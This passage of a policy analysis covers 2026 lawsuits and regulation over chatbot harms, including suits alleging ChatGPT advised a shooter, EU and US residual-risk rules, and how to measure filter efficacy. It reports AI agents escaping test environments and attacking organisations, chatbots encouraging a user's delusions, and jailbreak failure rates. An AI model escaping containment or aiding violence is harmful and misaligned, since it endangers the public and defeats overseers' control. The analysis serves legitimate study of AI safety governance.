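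*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by late July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes the litigation as still under way on 1 December. Coordinating the suits lets the court handle shared questions once, but it doesn't show that any claim is sound.

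### Shootings and state governments

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that the accused man, who pleaded not guilty, exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT advised him on weapons and timing and encouraged his delusions. She also alleges that the conversations taken together "would have led any thinking human" to see that he was planning an attack, according to extracts in EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026).

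OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given facts widely available from public sources. This applies the marginal risk argument to legal causation, because if the answers didn't change what the gunman did, they didn't cause the deaths. It doesn't address the rest of Joshi's case, because a search engine would have given the gunman the same facts without encouraging him or having access to his whole conversation.

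In September, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it sought to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI moved in late November to dismiss several of them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

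Florida filed the first state suit in June 2026, and in September its attorney general asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI developing models (Bonifacic, 2026, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts.

The eight states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) says the states want financial penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. OpenAI's spokesman said that "no system is perfect" and that the company would keep improving its protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

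A consumer protection suit can avoid the hardest part of a wrongful death case, which is proving that the chatbot caused a particular death, because the dispute is mainly about what the company told buyers. ISO/IEC's advice against the name "safety helmet" is relevant here, since an imperfect safeguard is easier to defend if its maker never implied that it was perfect.

| Case | Subject | Status | Latest reported step |
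|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Ruling, then settlement | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine* and the coordinated California cases | Suicides and other harm to ChatGPT users | Allegations | Still under way on 1 December |
| Stalking victim's suit | User restored after a safety flag | Allegation | Filed in April 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | School shooting | Allegations | 30 complaints filed in September |
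| Florida State University suits | Mass shooting | Allegations | OpenAI's motion to dismiss amended suits, November |
| Florida | Danger to users and the public | Allegation | Emergency order requested in September |
| Eight other states | Misleading safety claims, public nuisance | Allegations | Filed on 14 October |

In a related case, a man killed his mother and then himself, and both estates blame ChatGPT. A federal judge ruled in April that the man's estate could sue separately from his mother's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). The ruling dealt with overlapping lawsuits and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for the deaths.

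### Three defences

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of somebody else's content. It fits chatbots poorly because they compose their own answers. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the Section 230 defence as highly unlikely to succeed.

Courts have also narrowed the defence for social media. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content on the platform. She rejected the free-speech defence for the same reason. Meta expects to win on appeal.

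Separating design from content is much harder with a chatbot. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, but a tendency to flatter users appears only in the words the chatbot writes. A filter is part of the design, but its purpose is to block certain words, so a court that holds a developer liable for a weak filter is in a sense penalising both a design choice and the answer that got through.

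This is why the free-speech defence is the most serious of the three. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) concerned two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher wasn't liable. It treated the book's paper and binding as a product, but not the ideas in it, and feared that liability would inhibit authors. FIRE argues that the same reasoning covers a chatbot's information, and that developers facing broad liability would stop their chatbots from discussing whole subjects. That fear is realistic, since strict filters already block many harmless requests.

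However, the *Winter* court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot resembles the mushroom book in *Winter* when it answers a factual question, and the compass when somebody relies on it to carry out a task. FIRE itself accepts that a chatbot's functions may not all deserve the same protection. A chatbot that encourages a particular person is a third case. In *Weirum*, the California court refused to let a broadcaster escape liability merely because it had caused the danger with words.

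OpenAI also argues that it provides a service, and strict product liability traditionally doesn't apply to services. In the California cases, it called ChatGPT a "software based service". Conway rejected a similar argument in *Garcia*, at least for design features, but the California and Florida courts haven't settled the question for ChatGPT. Even if OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence.

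A plaintiff who defeats these defences can still lose. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that in *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a federal court in New York dismissed gambling addiction claims because state law required a physical injury for product liability. A user whose delusions led to debt or divorce could face the same obstacle in New York.

### Does testing create liability?

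A cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to measure its failure rate, because if it publishes a miss rate of 3%, a plaintiff can say the developer knew that some people would get harmful help. *Garcia* gives this worry some support. In 2021 Google had decided not to launch the chatbot model, and employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into its words. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Conway held that the allegation could support an inference that Google knew the later product was defective.

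A company gains little by avoiding tests. Comment m to section 2 of the Restatement makes sellers responsible for reasonable testing before sale, and treats them as knowing what such testing would have revealed. A developer that didn't test is therefore in much the same position as one that tested and ignored the result. Keeping the results secret also helps little, since plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a case is under way.

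Knowledge matters more for punitive damages, which courts award to punish conduct such as knowingly disregarding a danger. A developer that measured a 3% miss rate and did nothing would risk these damages, much more for its inaction than for running the test. One that published the figure and worked to reduce it would have good evidence that it took the danger seriously.

Fixing a fault can also give plaintiffs evidence. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's similar rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. Despite that ruling, OpenAI later announced that it had cut its rate of bad answers about suicide, and the Raines might be able to show a jury that improvement as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

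The incentive not to look for misuse is probably stronger for account monitoring than for testing. A test shows that some unknown user will get harmful help, but monitoring can identify a particular person planning violence. If that knowledge creates a duty to warn, a company may avoid the duty by not monitoring. Courts could remove this advantage by treating the failure to monitor as careless.

### Does a rival's better filter prove a defect?

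FAR.AI found that some leading companies' models were much better protected than others, and a plaintiff could argue that the better protected ones prove a safer design was available. The Restatement allows courts to compare competing products, and a filter already in use is much better evidence of feasibility than an expert's sketch of one.

The comparison must still be relevant to the injury. FAR.AI tested requests about weapons and cyberattacks, so its results reveal little about how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. The alternative must also have been feasible when the company supplied its product, so a filter from 2026 is weak evidence of what the company could have done about a conversation in 2024. A court should also weigh the whole design, including how many harmless requests the rival's filter blocks.

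Even a clearly better filter might not have prevented the injury. Suppose a developer's filter misses 2% of dangerous requests and a rival's misses 1.2%. If every request that gets past the rival's filter also gets past the developer's, the rival's would have stopped 40% of the requests the developer's missed. That isn't enough for a plaintiff, who must usually show that the better design would *probably* have prevented the harm. But if the two filters' errors were independent, the rival's would have stopped 98.8% of those requests, even though the published miss rates would be the same.

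A plaintiff can get better evidence by running the actual conversation through the rival's filter. That would show whether the filter would have blocked the request, though not what the person would have done next. A determined attacker might have reworded the request or switched to another chatbot. Someone in distress is less likely to have done either, so the argument that the filter would have prevented the harm is stronger for vulnerable users than for victims of a planned crime.

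The developer's own earlier product may be the easiest safer design for a plaintiff to prove was possible. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, allege that OpenAI removed programming that would have ended his conversations about drugs, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. If they can prove it, OpenAI could hardly argue that the safeguard was impossible to build. OpenAI has said that the version he used is no longer available.

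### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, a question still disputed in American courts. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older versions of a chatbot stay under the previous rules, although a substantial modification can count as a new product. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may leave some open-weight models uncovered.

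A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and the directive's introductory text extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. That would make it hard to blame a teenager for using a chatbot like a teenager. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, and a company can't exclude its liability in its terms of use. (The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse.)

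Under the directive, a product is not defective *solely* because a better one is on the market or because the maker later released an improved version. A European claimant could still cite a rival's filter as part of a broader case.

It also reduces what a company gains by hiding failure rates. When a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

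When a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's role does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. A criminal's involvement therefore does not automatically free the maker from liability, but the victim must still prove that the defect was a cause or benefit from a presumption that it was.

In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The introductory text of the EU's new product liability directive likewise says that information is not a product. A developer can therefore argue that the directive covers its software but not the content of the software's answers, and European judges will have to decide how to separate the two.

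### Proposals in the US Senate

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill from the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The Senate Judiciary Committee has advanced a different bill, the GUARD Act, by 22 votes to none. HNGN's *Senate Panel Unanimously Advances Bill to Ban AI Companion Chatbots for Children* (2026) reports that it would ban companion chatbots for minors and impose $100,000 penalties on providers whose chatbots encourage children towards self-harm. The GUARD Act would not set general rules on who must compensate victims.

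Other proposals differ mainly in how much fault a victim would have to prove. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 includes strict liability. Victims would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). In September, Hawley outlined a narrower plan that would make companies liable for harm by AI agents they had designed recklessly, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so a developer with ordinary but imperfect safeguards would probably not be liable under Hawley's plan but might be under Blackburn's.

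Supporters would have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), so the first answers are more likely to come from the judges in San Francisco and Florida.

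## How much remaining risk do regulators accept?

Unlike courts, which decide after an injury whether a developer should have prevented it, regulators try to decide beforehand how much risk a developer may leave in place. For AI, they have almost never expressed that limit as a number. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to reduce residual risk to an "acceptable" level, and a voluntary code under the Act lets developers of the most capable models define that level themselves. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, and Britain's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots too. The table compares these laws with one company's policy and with the approach of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates British workplaces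 such as chemical plants and does use numbers.

| Standard | Who sets the limit | What counts as acceptable | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | The developer | Residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable" | The developer, then national authorities | Corrections, withdrawal from sale, fines |
| EU Code of Practice (most capable models) | The developer | Risks "determined to be acceptable", with a safety margin | The Commission's AI Office | No release until the risk is lower; fines under the Act |
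| California SB 53 | The developer | No set level; the developer publishes its own "thresholds" | State attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 243 | Nobody | No set level; the operator needs a "protocol" against suicide and self-harm content | Injured users, by suing | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | No set level; the developer publishes its own plan | State attorney general and a new state office | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
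| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom, through its codes | "Proportionate measures" that "effectively mitigate and manage" risks | Ofcom | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI | OpenAI holds the model back |
| HSE (workplaces) | The regulator | Yearly chance of death below 1 in 10,000 for the public, and as low as reasonably practicable | HSE inspectors and the courts | Orders to stop work, prosecution |

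### The EU's "acceptable" residual risk

The AI Act takes much of its vocabulary from product safety. The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe risk and reasonably foreseeable misuse much as ISO/IEC do, but they also cover misuse that arises when a system interacts with other software, including other AI. A developer therefore has to consider what both people and other software might do with its system.

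Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers of high-risk systems must take measures so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment. In practice the developer makes it first, and an authority may disagree later. Developers must also take these measures in much the same order as ISO/IEC's, with better design first and information for users last.

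One clause requires developers to estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the clause requiring them to adopt measures refers back only to the risks of *intended* use. Read literally, these clauses require developers to estimate the risks of misuse but not to address them. But paragraph 5 requires developers to eliminate or reduce all the risks they have evaluated, as far as "technically feasible". Authorities will probably prefer this wider reading, since there is little point in making developers estimate risks they can then ignore.

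Article 9 does require developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a company has to choose its pass mark, such as a miss rate below 1%, before it sees the result. But the article doesn't connect the pass mark to an amount of harm, and a 1% miss rate can leave a very small or very large risk.

Lawmakers disagreed about how much residual risk to accept when they drafted the Act. The Commission's first proposal required developers to judge "any" residual risk acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called that approach unworkable and supported amendments to introduce reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. The final text moves part of the way toward those amendments. It refers to the "relevant" residual risk and covers only risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or information for users.

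Most chatbots won't come under Article 9, because it applies only to high-risk systems. These are systems used in fields such as employment, education and migration, or built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A chatbot that sorts job applications would be covered, but a general one that explains how to make a poison probably would not. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

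### What the Commission can do now

Different rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as risk from the most advanced abilities that significantly affects the EU market because of its reach or its effects on health, safety, rights or society. The Commission's list of these risks includes chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

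The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So the EU can already act against a leading chatbot's weak safeguards, although its rule on "acceptable" residual risk in high-risk systems won't apply for another year.

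So far the Commission has requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, and one set covered safety, outside testing and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early November it sent more to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The agents' escapes are a different failure from a chatbot helping a criminal, but the Commission has the same problem as anyone trying to calculate a failure rate, because it sees only the cases somebody reported.

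Formal proceedings may follow. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

The Commission also has few people for this work. McNeil (2026) of the Associated Press reported in July that the Commission's new AI enforcement team had 38 members. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the advocacy group Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030. Pour Demain also helped write an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complaining that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

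### A limit that developers write themselves

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to assess a systemic risk. Independent experts set out the steps in a code that developers can follow to show that they comply. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each developer to write down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, to justify that method, and to release a model only if the risk is acceptable under it. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a template for this written account.

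Suppose a developer's new model might help people make a chemical weapon. The developer first defines risk tiers, which the Code requires to be measurable and based on what the model can do. In the lowest tier, a model helps no more than a textbook would. In the middle tier, it helps people with basic training make a weapon, and in the highest, it helps experts design new ones. A trial with volunteers puts the new model in the middle tier.

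The developer decides to release a model in that tier only if it adds less than one expected death a year. It estimates 200 serious attempts a year. In red-teaming, 2% of attempts got past the safeguards. Experts think an answer from the model raises a person's chance of success by half a percentage point, and a successful attack would kill 20 people. The added harm is 200 × 2% × 0.5% × 20 = 0.4 expected deaths a year, which is under the limit.

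But the Code also requires a safety margin, which must allow for future improvements in the model, errors in the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards. Tests often make safeguards look stronger than they are, so the developer assumes the real failure rate is five times the measured one. That raises the estimate to two deaths a year, so the model can't be released. The developer then improves its filters until the measured rate is 0.8%. With the margin, the estimate is now 0.8 deaths a year, and the release can go ahead.

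Before it does, the developer must send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, the estimate reaches one death at 250 attempts a year, so the developer would have to reconsider if its monitoring suggested that more people were trying.

A second developer has the same model and the original 2% failure rate, but chooses a margin of two instead of five. Its estimate is 0.8 deaths, so it releases the model at once. A third keeps the margin of five but sets its limit at five deaths a year, and also releases the model. All three have followed the steps. The AI Office could reject one of the justifications, but the Code sets no figure to compare them with. The developers don't have to use numbers, because Samwald and colleagues accept estimates such as "probability: unlikely" combined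 with "impact: high", and the three decisions might look identical in those terms.

The Code is stricter about evidence. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks. The developer's report must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place against what the model can do at full ability, so the AI Office can see how much the safeguards reduce risk. Independent evaluators must get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These duties could produce much of the evidence that outsiders lack, though the developer's report goes to the AI Office and not to the public.

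One provision of the Code is based on marginal risk. A developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if some open-weight model is already more capable. This is sensible because a thief would gain little, but it also means that every strong open-weight release removes the requirement for some closed models.

### Publish a plan and follow it

American states require less. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest models and earn over $500 million a year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the central duty, to publish a framework covering "defining and assessing thresholds" for abilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Such a threshold marks the level of ability at which the company must consider further action, but it doesn't limit the risk that remains afterwards. The company must also describe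 its safeguards, but the law doesn't require them to meet any particular standard.

A company breaks SB 53 mainly by failing to publish a framework, failing to follow it, or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Stricter promises are easier to break, and breaking them can lead to a fine, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to promise little, although customers, insurers and European regulators may push for stricter ones. A later version of METR's template marks the parts that come from SB 53, so a single document can serve both California and the EU.

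The law covers only very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people died, falls below that threshold, as do nearly all cases of fraud and every individual suicide.

SB 53 also excludes information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, but only from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore defend itself by pointing to a library or a search engine, but not by arguing that a rival's chatbot gives the same help.

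New York nearly set a limit on remaining risk. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, much as they do in negligence cases. The amended law dropped the ban and closely follows California's approach, though it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days.

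SB 243 is the only one of the three aimed at people in distress. Operators may offer a companion chatbot only if they have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made. That figure will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean more users in distress, better detection or more false alarms. The law also doesn't require a count of users the chatbot failed to help.

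The federal government has set no limit either. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026. The same month, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry to Reuters. The commission's legal test for unfair business practices could apply to weak safeguards. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This is in effect a test of residual risk, but it fits harm to a vulnerable user better than harm to a criminal's victim, who may never have been the company's customer.

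Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to regulating the safeguards themselves. Companies it covers must take "proportionate" measures to manage the risks they have identified and use systems designed to prevent children from coming across material that encourages suicide. The Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with each other on the service or if it searches the web, but a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time can fall outside it. Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok's images was still undecided in October after nine months, which shows how long it can take to enforce such a loosely worded duty.

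### What developers have called "sufficient"

The law mostly refers back to the developers, so their own policies matter a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum separates two kinds of limit in these policies. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model could enable extreme harm without safeguards. A residual risk threshold determines whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Developers describe capability thresholds in some detail but residual risk thresholds in only a phrase. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Microsoft's must "effectively reduce" potential harms. Amazon is a little more specific, giving the example of preventing people from *reliably* getting at the dangerous ability. Safeguards that a jailbreak occasionally gets past might still meet that standard.

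xAI, the maker of Grok, did publish a number. Its August 2025 framework accepted a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This is a failure rate, though, and the risk it leaves depends on who is asking and how often. The same framework also argued that a model's expected benefits "may outweigh" the risks that a benchmark identifies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that it doesn't define how the company decides on a release.

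The thresholds also depend on the baseline. OpenAI sets its threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparing a beginner who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compare their models with what is available now. As rivals release stronger models, the same ability can drop below Microsoft's threshold while staying above OpenAI's.

Several companies may weaken their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI may relax its requirements when another company releases a similarly capable model without comparable protection, but it must first confirm that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Google warns that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them. Anthropic's older policy had a similar exception. In February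 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

These clauses have some justification, because the public may end up no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on. But they tie the acceptable level of risk to the behaviour of the least careful serious competitor, and any company can see itself as the careful one.

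In practice, a safeguard has always counted as "sufficient" even if some people can get through it. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, and companies still released those systems, often after repairing what the testers had found. Anthropic considers a filter ready for ordinary use although testers found one serious weakness in about 1,736 hours. The working standard seems to be that a jailbreak should take a skilled person a long time to find, and developers apply it far more strictly to biological weapons than to most other subjects. This standard may well be reasonable, but none of the policies commits a company to a particular number of hours.

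### A regulator that uses numbers

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. If a worker's chance of being killed by the job is above about 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk is unacceptable, whatever the benefits. For members of the public who live near a hazardous site and didn't choose the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask for further safety measures. Between these limits, the risk is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable, a test known as ALARP.

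ALARP comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a rockfall. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may stop only when these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a measure would prevent 0.4 deaths a year. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the measure is worth £400,000 a year. A company would have to adopt it if it cost £300,000 a year, and probably even if it cost £1 million, because two or three times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. It could refuse if the measure cost £40 million. In a prosecution under the main British safety law, the company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

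A company whose product is within the upper limit must still adopt every reasonably practicable measure to reduce the risk. If 1.2 million vulnerable people used a product that raised each one's yearly chance of death by just under 1 in 10,000, the product would be within the individual limit but would still kill nearly 120 people a year. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* likewise requires, as a minimum for accepting a risk, that it meet the ministry's tolerability limits and be reduced as far as reasonably practicable.

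*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to interpret the Act's "acceptable" residual risk partly through ALARP. The fit is imperfect. Article 9 requires developers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", whereas the judges in 1949 distinguished what is reasonably practicable from what is physically possible. ALARP as they framed it also weighs the burden on the owner, but much of the burden of a stricter filter falls on the people whose harmless requests it blocks. A fair version for AI would have to count that burden too.

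### Should AI have numerical limits?

HSE also considers the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. SB 53 uses nearly the same number of people, so the two can be combined.

Suppose 200 people a year seriously try to use a chatbot to carry out such an attack, and its safeguards fail for 2% of them, so four get an answer. To stay within HSE's limit, each answer can raise the chance of a successful attack by at most 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 60,000 trials in which nobody succeeded because of the chatbot's help, and no one will run that many. A developer that claims to be within the limit is therefore relying on expert opinion, even if it gives a precise figure.

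If experts think an answer adds a 1 in 100 chance of success, the chatbot would cause an attack every 25 years on average, which is 200 times the limit. The experts could be wrong by a factor of ten in each of several ways, and these errors could partly cancel out or all go in the same direction. But an estimate of 200 times the limit is still a strong reason to hold the model back, whereas an estimate just under the limit is very weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

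The main reason to want numerical limits despite bad data is that a limit on risk of the kind SaferAI wants, unlike a limit on the failure rate, takes account of a growing user base. Numbers also make disagreements visible. The three developers with the same model would have to defend a margin of two against a margin of five, or a limit of five deaths against a limit of one.

The main objection to numerical risk limits for AI, given by the Frontier Model Forum, is that the estimates mostly rest on expert judgement, whereas those in nuclear engineering often rest on records of how often parts have failed. AI estimates also have to cover people who deliberately try to defeat the safeguards, which is less of a concern in aviation. A developer that wants to release a model can choose guesses that bring it under the limit, and an official with a small staff may find it hard to prove them wrong.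 A false number could be worse than admitting that the risk is unknown, because it may end discussion of the risk.

Regulators also have to decide whose risk the number limits. HSE can attach a limit to one chemical plant. But if ten companies each run a chatbot with a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, the public faces a yearly chance of about 1 in 500. To hold the total to 1 in 5,000, a regulator would have to divide the permitted risk among the companies, and small developers would compete with OpenAI for a share.

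HSE's experience suggests a middle course. It treats its numbers as guides, and its inspectors mostly check whether a company follows good practice. An AI regulator could likewise set a rough upper limit for mass-casualty harms, require every developer to publish its estimate and the guesses behind it, and refuse a release only when the estimate is far over the limit. Below the limit, it could apply the ALARP test by asking why a developer hasn't adopted a filter that a competitor already runs. It could ask this without anyone knowing the number of attempts or the chance that an attack succeeds. Several companies would struggle to answer, since FAR.AI's tests found some leading models more than a hundred times cheaper to break than others.

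Someone still has to set the upper limit on acceptable risk. The Forum, whose members build the models, accepts that the final decision needs public debate and shouldn't be left to developers. HSE consulted the public before setting its figures, which covered industries whose accidents people had already seen.

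## Can the methods used to measure vaccines and drugs measure AI safeguards?

HSE could put numbers on tolerable risk because people had been counting deaths at work for generations. Medical researchers have long counted failures too, so they can say roughly how often a vaccine, contraceptive or blood test fails, and for whom. Some of their methods would work on AI safeguards today, but others need data that nobody has collected.

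### Efficacy in a trial

The main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine gave injections to 43,448 people. Chance decided whether each person got the vaccine or a placebo, and the participants didn't know which they had received. Starting a week after the second dose, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19. Vaccine efficacy is the relative risk reduction under another name:

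*efficacy = 1 − (risk with the vaccine ÷ risk without it)*

Each group had about 21,700 people, so the risks were 0.037% and 0.746%, and the efficacy was 95%.

The vaccine efficacy formula works unchanged for filters. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a test of the Jev filter on 720 harmful prompts from two public sets. The model answered 527 of them without the filter and 17 with it, which is an efficacy of 96.8%. Filter testers don't need to randomise, because they can send the same prompt with and without the filter, whereas nobody can be both vaccinated and unvaccinated.

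But the 95% and the 96.8% measure different things. People in the vaccine trial went about their normal lives, and some were exposed to the virus as it spread. Every prompt in the filter test was deliberately harmful, and no one reworded a blocked prompt and tried again. That is closer to a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a pathogen. A challenge trial can quickly compare two vaccines, and a fixed set of prompts can do the same for two filters, but neither measures how often ordinary exposure leads to harm.

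The outcomes differ too. The vaccine trial counted people who were ill and had a positive test, while the Jev test counted any reply that got past the filter and that the software didn't recognise as a refusal, whether or not it would have helped a criminal. The software also made mistakes, and in one case it misclassified a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

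The choice of outcome can change the result a great deal. *A comprehensive analysis of the efficacy and effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines* pooled studies of the Omicron variant and found that vaccines prevented 32.7% of infections with one branch of it, 64.8% of illnesses with symptoms and 75.6% of severe cases. A filter could likewise be poor at blocking isolated harmful facts but good at blocking complete instructions. There was a gap of this kind in Anthropic's first bounty. An efficacy figure for a filter means little unless the developer says which outcome was counted.

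### From efficacy to effectiveness

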